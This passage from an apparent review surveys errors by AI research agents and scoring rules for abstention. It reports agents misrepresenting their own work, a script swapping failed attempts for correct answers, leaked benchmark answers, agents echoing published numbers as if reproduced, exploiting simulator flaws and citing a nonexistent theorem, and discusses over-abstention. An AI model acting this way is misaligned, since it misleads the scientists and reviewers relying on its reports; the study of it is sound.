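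The survey by Codreanu and colleagues also suggests that errors may now go undiscovered for longer. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Physical experiments often expose a wrong result that looked fine on a computer, so a longer wait for experiments probably delays its discovery. However, the survey did not measure how long errors last. The delay should vary by field. Codreanu told Hall that formal rules can verify a mathematical proof, while a predicted protein function needs a test in a living system.

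### Looking for errors with and without the run

Even a scientist who checks may not find the error. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using a paper about an agent's work on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They altered the paper so that parts of it misrepresented the agent's code or logs, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find the errors. Four reviewers received the paper and the code. The other four also received the saved records of the run and an audit agent that could search the records and answer questions about them.

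The reviewers with only the paper and code reported 21 problems in total, one of which matched a planted error. The other group reported 33, of which 14 matched. Reviewers in that group found an average of 3.5 different planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first group. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real problems that the researchers hadn't planted.

The sample was very small, and the team was testing its own system. The experiment also can't show whether the records or the audit agent caused the difference, because the second group had both.

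Another test in the same study separates the two, although it used only AI auditors. The researchers took 50 claims from an agent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that an auditor flagged with the share of the claims it flagged that had been altered. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had the records of the run, and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. To score as low as 0.268, the auditor must have accepted most of the altered claims.

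Missing caveats were hard to detect even with the records. One of the other agents in the study had warned in its report that it chose and evaluated its model on the same data, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The researchers deleted this warning, and all three auditors who examined that version missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

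People who see only an agent's output have trouble finding faults in its code. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. The bugs were in the code's logic, and many different bugs can produce the same visible symptom.

### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI can also mislead scientists about how much they know. People easily mistake an explanation they have access to for one they could give themselves, so scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they have considered every testable hypothesis when they have considered only those that AI can test. They may also see the AI as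 objective when it reflects the viewpoints in its training data.

The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* similarly argues that, in data analysis, researchers may overestimate their understanding because a tool has produced confident-seeming results from data they never fully engaged with. If so, they would be less likely to catch a confident error, because they would see little reason to check an analysis they believe they understand.

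Scientists have always relied on work they could not check. Few biologists have read the source code of their statistics software, and most large collaborations include specialists whose methods their colleagues don't fully understand. Faults in a statistics package tend to become known because thousands of people use the same version, but an agent may write new code for every analysis, and often nobody else will run it.

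A second reply is that the effect depends on what the scientist delegates. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) suggests that AI that organises evidence for inspection may strengthen a scientist's judgement, while AI that supplies both a conclusion and its apparent justification may leave the scientist less room to judge independently. The reviewers with an audit agent are an example of the first case, because they used AI to examine a paper and found more of its errors.

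Messeri and Crockett's argument is theoretical, and the evidence for it in working scientists is still indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised trust without improving judgement, which is consistent with the argument, but their participants rated the model's answers and not their own understanding. A direct test would ask scientists how well they understand an agent's analysis, then have them explain it step by step.

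### When agents check other agents

If scientists have too little time to check results, other agents could do some of the checking. The largest test so far comes from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a preprint led by researchers at alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

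Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their work before they published it, making 32 corrections in total. Agents also recomputed main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This record is much better than the one in *Into the Unknown*, where most papers misreported the agents' own work. One likely reason is that the society kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

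Checking was much less reliable when agents read only the text. One laboratory founded a journal whose agent referees reviewed manuscripts without running the code. In a test, these referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all submissions were broken, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability that a paper was broken only from 50% to 52%.

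If referees object to a disclosed weakness as often as to a hidden one, an author gains nothing in review by disclosing it, which is a serious problem for honest reporting.

Reading the code gave clearer results. During an outage that stopped the referees, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

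A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. Major criticisms were thus more than twice as likely to overturn a conclusion, but nobody could tell from the text which half of them would do so.

Running the code did not help agents interpret the results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, agents treated a non-significant difference as proof of no effect, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, in one case plotting thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many of the agents used models from the same families and had the same blind spots, so a second agent would often have accepted the same mistake.

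Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. The rigour rating deserves some caution because the two Gemini models that produced it read the papers without running any code, and text-only judges had performed poorly elsewhere in the project. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones.

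### Building on a wrong result

A wrong result does more damage when later work depends on it. In the training contest that Shi and colleagues analysed, agents based most of their follow-up experiments on improvements that weren't real.

A wrong result can also go unnoticed when a scientist is involved. In one of Queen and colleagues' case studies, a computational biologist used their system to study gene regulation in immune cells. In the third round of analysis, the agent had to find paralogs, which are genes that arose by duplication of a common ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family, even though that prefix marks cell-surface molecules, many of them unrelated. The error undermined that round's conclusion, and the team discovered it only in a later audit.

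*The Socratic PAUSE* describes how conversation alone could lead a researcher to rely on a wrong result. The researcher suggests a tentative idea, the AI elaborates on it, and the researcher includes the elaboration in the next prompt as if it were established. The evidence for this loop comes from social settings, so applying it to research is an extrapolation.

How far errors spread through the agent society is harder to say. Its citation chains were no deeper than expected by chance, which would limit how far an error could travel. But in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader. If a leader's score came from leaked answers, as in the withdrawn paper, many other agents might have followed it in the wrong direction.

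Attempts to reproduce a result should eventually expose such errors, but agents can undermine this safeguard too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents tried to reproduce published findings in social science. When the necessary materials were missing, the agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the original paper. They should have abstained, because a reader would take the matching numbers as independent confirmation. Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result.

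None of these studies traced an agent's error into later research by other scientists. Doing so would require knowing which published results came from agents, and authors often don't disclose this. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist quoted by Xu, says most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few declare it. It is therefore plausible that agents' errors are accumulating in the literature, but the evidence for this comes from within runs and experiments like these.

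### Fewer null claims

A false finding is easier to correct if other researchers publish their failures to find the effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, present evidence that such reports have become rarer. They searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for sentences that stated no effect, no relationship or no difference. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no such statement. The share without one had been falling before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields.

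The timing doesn't show that AI caused the change. Researchers may have moved towards larger datasets, in which non-significant results are less common. Bao and colleagues also read only abstracts, where a null statement may be a finding, a prior expectation or a standard phrase. They tested whether language models remove null statements when polishing a text, and found that the proportion of null statements was unchanged after a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

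Another possible cause is that AI seldom suggests null hypotheses. The researchers gave 26 language models the background and the central puzzle from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human authors had predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted a null, none of the models did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because authors may have had preliminary results that the models lacked, but the gap remained when models could read the paper's introduction or search the web.

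A null claim, such as "this drug has no effect", answers the question and can be a confident error, as it often was in the agent society. An abstention, such as "this trial was too small to tell", leaves the question open. Scientists are less likely to get credit for either than for a positive finding. In the agent society, negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the society's studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, so agents will report many negative results, at least where they lose nothing by it.

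## What a confident error costs compared with a non-answer

Whether an agent should give a doubtful answer or abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and on the consequences of a right answer, a wrong answer, and no answer. These consequences vary widely between kinds of research. A computer can reject a faulty formal proof in seconds, while a laboratory can work for months on a wrong drug target.

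### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose an agent has a result that is right with probability q. A right result is worth V to the scientist, a wrong one that the scientist follows costs L, and an abstention is worth A. The expected value of answering is qV − (1 − q)L, so the agent should answer when this is greater than A. Solving for q gives the confidence threshold:

$$q^* = \frac{L + A}{V + L}$$

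In a hypothetical example, a lab asks an agent which gene to study next. A right answer saves the lab 2,000 dollars of searching, and a wrong answer wastes 20,000 dollars on experiments if the lab follows it. An abstention is worth 0 because it leaves the lab where it started. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if the agent's chance of being right is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. At 80%, answering loses the lab 2,400 dollars on average.

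The lab can also check the answer first. If a check costs c and catches a share d of the errors, the lab pays c every time but follows only the errors that the check misses. The expected value becomes qV − (1 − q)(1 − d)L − c, and the threshold becomes:

$$q^*_{\text{check}} = \frac{(1-d)L + c + A}{V + (1-d)L}$$

A 200-dollar check that catches 80% of errors lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 4,200/6,000, or 70%. At 80% confidence, answering with the check gains the lab 600 dollars on average. The check pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − q)dL, is greater than its cost, c. In this example, that is true at any confidence below 98.75%.

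This calculation assumes that the check never rejects a right answer, that an error it catches costs the lab only the 200 dollars, and that the agent's stated confidence is accurate. If the agent states 95% but is right only 75% of the time, a lab that skips the check expects to gain 900 dollars per answer but loses 3,500 on average. The calculation also assumes that the lab runs the check, which busy scientists often don't. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes. Every row below the first includes the check.

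| Version of the example | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| No check | 91% |
| 200-dollar check that catches 80% of errors | 70% |
| The check catches every error | 10% |
| The check catches only half the errors | 85% |
| The check also rejects 20% of right answers | 75% |
| The lab runs the check only half the time | 86% |
| A followed error costs 200,000 dollars | 96% |
| An abstention costs the lab 500 dollars | 62% |
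| An abstention saves the lab 400 dollars | 77% |

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. They prove that as the cost of an error rises, the best choice can move from acting at once to checking first and then, if the check is imperfect, to abstaining without a check. In the lab example at 90% confidence, the lab should use the answer unchecked if following a wrong answer would cost less than $2,500, check it if the cost is between $2,500 and $80,000, and abstain above that. Above $90,000, the lab should not follow the answer even if it passes the check, so checking could not change its decision.

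### Proofs and code

When a check catches every error and an abstention is worth nothing, the threshold is c/V. Formal mathematics comes close to this. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program checks each step against the stated theorem. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an open-weight model searches for such proofs. On PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, the model charges were 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts. An agent in this position has almost no reason to abstain, because the charge is small and includes its wrong guesses, and nobody has to read them.

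A Lean check covers only the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the one the mathematician had in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the paper describes as normal for frontier mathematics.

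Tests do a similar job for software. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that easily produced code usually leads to progress because each version has to run and pass strong tests, whereas in much of empirical science only an experiment can provide the test. Scientific code often falls between these two cases. The astrophysics agent's code ran but produced wrong curves for the cosmic microwave background, and the agent had no known curve to compare them with.

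### Proofs that people have to read

Most research mathematics isn't written in Lean, so experts have to check it, and a wrong proof takes up their time even if nobody ever relies on it. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributors have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts cost 8 to 16 dollars per problem. Grading the four entrants' 39 solutions took 30 mathematicians, with two or three assigned to each solution.

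Google DeepMind built its mathematics agent, Aletheia, with the consequences of confident errors in mind. One part of the agent proposes a proof and another checks it for faults, and the agent can return "No solution found". Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions on the ten problems of First Proof's first round. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported no solution or produced nothing before the deadline, and the paper counts these outcomes together. A final filter also withheld one version's proof for Problem 3 after judging it wrong.

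Aletheia solved six of the ten problems by majority expert opinion, counting the better of the two versions' proofs for each problem. Each version answered six problems. One was right on four and the other on five, including a proof on which seven experts split five to two. So even an agent designed to withhold doubtful work gave a wrong or inadequate answer in 3 of 12 cases. If both versions had always answered, a mathematician would have had up to eight more doubtful proofs to read. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in return for higher accuracy, because expert time is so limited.

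Human proofs existed for all four problems the agent left unsolved. "No solution found" was therefore accurate about the agent's search, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that the problem was out of reach.

An AI checker could reduce the burden on experts, but the assumption of no false alarms would no longer hold. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested one on Aletheia's two proofs for Problem 7. The checker rejected the flawed proof, which had been edited to isolate its main error, in nine of ten runs. But it failed to validate the correct proof in three runs, and accepted it only after the researchers supplied an unstated assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. The test used only one proof of each kind, so these results are not reliable error rates.

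### Screening many candidates

When an agent searches through hundreds of possibilities, a scientist can tolerate a very high error rate as long as each check takes little effort relative to the value of a success. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The agent returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that the team could clearly mark as right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but solved a misread or badly stated problem, and only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

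An error rate above 90% would be disastrous if people acted on every answer. Here, mathematicians, most of them not specialists, quickly cut the list to 27, which specialists then examined. If checking catches nearly every error, a hit rate of 6.5% is worthwhile as long as checking one candidate takes less than 6.5% of the effort that a success would justify. The agent's filtering also mattered, because the team says it could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems. The team did not grade the 488 answers that the agent held back, so nobody knows how many of them were right.

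The value of a success was harder to establish than its correctness. The longest step was checking whether each solution was already in the literature, and 8 of the 13 were. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

Abstention becomes more valuable when a lab can check only a fixed number of candidates. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI discovery, shows that when checking candidates takes far more resources than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on checking capacity. Suppose a lab can test ten candidates a month and an agent proposes 50, of which ten are right. If the lab tests ten at random, it will find two right ones on average. If the agent first withholds the 25 it trusts least, and two of those are right, ten random picks from the rest will include 3.2 right ones on average. A list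 of all 50 ranked by confidence would work at least as well and discard nothing.

### Laboratory work and medical evidence

In laboratory science, acting on an error can cost far more than the analysis that produced it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the cost of producing a hypothesis is approaching zero while physical tests remain expensive. They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs 2.6 billion dollars. Clinical trials also compete for a limited number of volunteers, so a trial of a bad drug candidate can delay a trial of a good one.

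Nobody seems to have published the cost of an agent's error that reached the laboratory. Queen and colleagues' agent, for example, treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family, and a lab that chose its next experiments from that list of genes would have paid to study unrelated ones. Simulations can catch some errors before they reach the laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues recommend them as filters but not as substitutes for experiments, partly because agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that make a bad candidate look successful.

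Reviews of medical evidence need separate confidence thresholds for different verdicts. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' claim-checking system, wrongly supporting a claim carries the largest penalty, wrongly refuting one carries a smaller penalty, and abstaining carries none, because they reason that endorsing an ineffective treatment usually does more harm than withholding judgement. With invented numbers, if a correct verdict earns 1 point, a false "supports" loses 20 and a false "refutes" loses 5, the system should answer "supports" only above 95% confidence but "refutes" above 83%.

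Taken alone, their ordering of costs would justify never answering, because abstaining costs nothing and no answer can do better than that. They avoid this by also setting how many claims the system must answer. In practice, abstaining often does have a cost, since it can leave patients without a treatment that works. Their own rules for medical questions also weaken the asymmetry between errors and abstentions, because they allow a "yes" when at least one key condition is supported and none is contradicted.

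### Errors that many people share

The thresholds so far concern one result and one user. Suppose 100 labs ask an agent the same question, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about five labs get a wrong answer and the other 95 contradict them. If all the answers come from the same model with the same flaw, there is a 5% chance that all 100 labs are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is five in both cases, but in the shared case no lab sees a conflicting result. Each lab's error looks like a replication of the others', so it will probably last longer and more work will depend on it.

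Shared errors also weaken checks. If a lab checks an answer by running the agent again, the second run can't expose a mistake that both runs make. If this lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50%, the threshold in the worked example rises from 70% to 85%. If the runs share all their errors, the threshold rises to 92%, slightly higher than with no check, because the lab still pays 200 dollars for a check that catches no errors.

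A developer can correct a shared flaw once for everyone who uses the model, but can't recall the experiments and papers that already depend on the wrong answer. Checking also takes repeated effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

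### The case against abstaining

Swapping the values in the lab example reverses the advice. If a right answer is worth 20,000 dollars and acting on a wrong one costs 2,000, answering has positive expected value above 9% confidence, even without a check. Much exploratory research has similar stakes, and an agent that stays silent until it is 90% sure will withhold most of the ideas worth trying.

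A wrong attempt can also be useful, because someone can test a definite claim and learn from where it fails, which they can't do with a remark like "this is a difficult problem". *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics problems, includes a prompt that tells the model to guess if it doesn't know and never to conclude that a problem is open. The prompt calls a full attempt that turns out to be wrong "far more valuable" than a hedge. But it also forbids the model to present an unproven step as an established result, and requires a last line listing what the model proved and what it assumed.

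Abstaining can also be a way of avoiding work. One fault that Lee and colleagues found in long research runs was a decision to stop pursuing an objective that the task had specified. In *CausaLab* (2026), where agents run experiments to work out which variables cause which, both successful and failed runs used only about half of their available experiments. On the smaller problems, accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when the agent was made to check its hypothesis once against the data it already had. An agent that abstained before this check would have given up on questions it could answer.

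When an agent abstains, the scientist has to do the work instead, which is why the threshold in the table falls as that work increases. Frequent warnings may also stop being useful, since a scientist who sees "uncertain" on every result can't tell which ones to check. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for more abstention by agents but accepts that refusing legitimate requests is a real failure.

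These are good arguments against withholding an answer, but they don't justify confident errors. A wrong conjecture does little harm when the reader knows it is a conjecture and can test it. The lab in the example loses 20,000 dollars because it treats a wrong answer as settled. An agent below the threshold can often still offer its best guess, if it labels the guess clearly enough that the lab tests it before building on it.

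### What a useful non-answer contains

A bare "I don't know" prevents the loss a wrong answer could cause, but it leaves the scientist to rediscover everything the agent learned. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose informed abstention, in which the agent names the specific condition that is missing and pauses before the next action. It then asks for clarification, runs one limited check or hands the decision to a person, and leaves a record of what it did. They developed the idea for agents that edit records or make payments, but it also applies to research.

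Suppose an agent has to name two knocked-down genes from RNA sequencing data. In a useful report, it might write that the reads clearly identify the first gene, but that three candidates remain for the second because their drops in expression are all within the noise. It would also list the methods it tried and suggest a targeted measurement of those three genes. If this report saves 400 dollars compared with a bare abstention, the confidence needed to name the second gene rises from 70% to 77%. Better non-answers therefore make it right to abstain more often.

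*Discover and Prove* (2026), a system for proving theorems, prompts its model not to guess if it can't find a complete solution, and to state the strongest partial result it can prove instead.

On Problem 4, a geometry problem in the second round of First Proof, the system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University made real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain that theorem. OpenAI had supplied a prompt instructing it not to return until it had a complete proof. The referees rejected both submissions, but while ChatGPT's would only lose a mathematician time, they could build on the progress in the ETH Zurich and Aarhus submission.

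Admitting a gap did not by itself make a submission useful. On Problem 5, about random processes, the system from the University of California, Los Angeles listed conditions that would imply the result and wrote that it had not shown any of them to hold. The referees found little new in the submission. On Problem 9, Princeton's system called its solution partial at the start but wrote much of the rest as if the solution were complete.

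The advice in a non-answer can also be wrong. If an agent reports that deeper sequencing would identify the gene, but the gene is silent in that type of cell, the lab pays for a sequencing run that cannot help.

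## Scoring rules that put a price on a wrong answer

A benchmark can account for these consequences by setting a penalty for each kind of mistake, and the penalties can determine which of two agents ranks higher. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 claims based on three published studies of Alzheimer's disease. The agents received unfiltered tables covering 5,029 participants, chose the participants, measurements and methods themselves, and then judged each claim to be supported, contradicted or undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged every claim three times, making 108 judgements per agent.

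To make the answer key, experts reviewed a reference analysis of each claim. They considered the size and uncertainty of the effect, and whether it held under other reasonable choices of method. They labelled a claim undetermined if the evidence was too weak to decide it.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the key | 79 | 79 |
| Too certain (gave a verdict on an undetermined claim) | 18 | 7 |
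| Too cautious (withheld a verdict the evidence supported) | 11 | 22 |
| Share correct without any data | 59% | 41% |

In every run, the agent's code reproduced the numbers the agent had reported. Neither agent ever called a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse. All their mistakes were in judging whether the evidence was strong enough for a verdict.

Two claims show the difference. The first is that cognitively normal people with deposits of both amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, develop dementia sooner than people with neither. Dementia developed in 6 of 36 people with both proteins and 2 of 342 with neither. All 16 versions of the reference analysis supported the claim, as did 98% of repeats with randomly redrawn participants. GPT-6 Astra called it undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, even though the lower end of its own 95% interval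 put the risk at least nine times higher. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called it supported.

The second claim is that people whose tau builds up faster also decline faster. It held in only 68% of the random redraws, and the experts labelled it undetermined, as did GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled it supported in all three runs. In one run, it relied on 94% of its alternative analyses being significant, although they all reused the same participants and its own interval for the effect included zero. When judging without data, both models had labelled both claims supported every time.

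Suppose a benchmark charges a points for each judgement that is too certain and b points for each that is too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 loses 18a + 11b and GPT-6 Astra loses 7a + 22b, so the difference is:

$$(18a + 11b) - (7a + 22b) = 11(a - b)$$

The ranking therefore depends only on which mistake carries the larger penalty. GPT-6 Astra scores 44 points higher than the other agent if the penalty is 5 points for false certainty and 1 for excess caution, and 44 points lower if the penalties are swapped. NIBench's own formula, which combines agreement with the key, reproducibility and sound data handling, gives both agents about 0.88.

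The experts' labels also depend on a cut-off. The experts accepted a claim that held in 98% of redraws but did not accept one that held in 68%. Under a more lenient standard, Claude Opus 5.5 would have been right about the second claim. The 108 judgements are also weaker evidence of the two agents' tendencies than their number suggests, because each agent judged the same claims three times and all three studies used the same group of participants. Each agent's 29 mistakes could come from as few as ten claims.

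### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If an answer is right with probability q, its expected score is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever q is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove this in a more general form. Whatever an agent believes about the answer key, abstaining earns 0. Every key it thinks possible accepts at least one response, so if the number of possible responses is finite, at least one of them must have some chance of earning the point. Giving that response therefore has a positive expected score. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers agents that search the web or run code.

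Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. When both models were prompted to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would have reversed the original ranking.

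### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

Now let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Putting these values into the lab's cost calculation shows that answering is better than abstaining when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

An evaluator who wants agents to answer only above a target confidence t can solve for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table shows the expected score for answering, q − (1 − q)λ, at three levels of confidence. The agent should abstain when this score is negative.

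| Target t | Penalty λ | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first version of Kalai and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2. Its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 67%.

High targets need large test sets. At the 90% target, an agent that answers everything and is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.50. On 100 questions, chance alone will typically shift its score by about 0.2, because each additional error lowers the average by 0.1. Many tests of scientific agents have fewer than 100 tasks.

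A penalty also gives the agent a reason to abstain, but doesn't help it recognise when it should. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which is the same rule on a different scale. An agent that is 95% confident will answer at every target in the table, even if its answers at that confidence are right only half the time.

### Stating the target in the question

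Most earlier tests that penalized wrong answers did not mention the penalty to the model. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold, t, in every question. They suggested instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and listing the points for a right answer, a mistake and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the confidence target. First, evaluators can grade objectively against a stated target even if they chose the number arbitrarily. This matters because the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, which varies with the problem and the user. Second, one model can be the best at every stated target by answering freely at 0% and cautiously at 90%. If the target is hidden, a model has to settle on one level of caution, and no single level suits every penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks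 to adopt stated targets, since a separate test for false answers has little influence if the best-known rankings still favour guessing.

Their 2026 paper tests whether stated scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok 4. A developer guided by these scores would therefore keep the safeguard only under the stated rule.

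Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't state the rule and 0.22 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models respond too little to a stated penalty.

Most users don't state a confidence target when they ask a question. A test with stated targets shows whether an agent can follow a target, but not whether it would choose a sensible one on its own. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and suggest that tests with hidden scoring rules could still measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error.

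### Partial credit and negative marking

A benchmark can give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, an agent should answer when q is above t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the penalty rule, so the two versions always rank agents in the same order.

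The two rules give different scores, though. An agent that never answers scores 0 under the penalty rule but t under partial credit, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) sets out. At a 90% target, it would score 0.9, which a reader could mistake for 90% accuracy. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless used partial credit in their experiment because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering makes sense only above 75% confidence.

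Kalai and colleagues list human exams that have used such rules, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess score zero on average, because 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0, while a student who can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing.

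As a familiar side effect, cautious students leave such questions blank anyway. Suppose two students each have a 40% chance of being right on 20 of these questions. The one who answers them all gains 5 points on average, and the one who skips them gains none, though they know the same amount. The exam then partly measures willingness to take risks, which can disadvantage a more cautious group of students.

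This is less of a flaw in an agent, because a scientist needs to know both how much the agent knows and how it acts on that knowledge. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent knows little. In one experiment, GPT-4o tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 77%. At a 50% target, it would lose points by withholding answers that were more likely right than wrong. Reporting accuracy under an instruction to always guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, separates what a model knows from how it decides whether to answer.

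### Scoring a stated probability

An evaluator can also ask the agent for the probability that its answer is right, and score that probability. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule for this because its expected loss is smallest when the agent states the true probability.

Another is the logarithmic score, which charges −ln p when the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. The expected loss and its derivative are:

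$$\ell(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \ell'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The derivative is negative below q and positive above it, so this loss is also smallest at p = q. The largest possible Brier loss for one answer is 1, while the logarithmic loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. One example sets the loss to the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. The table gives expected losses when the true chance of a right answer is 70%.

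| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

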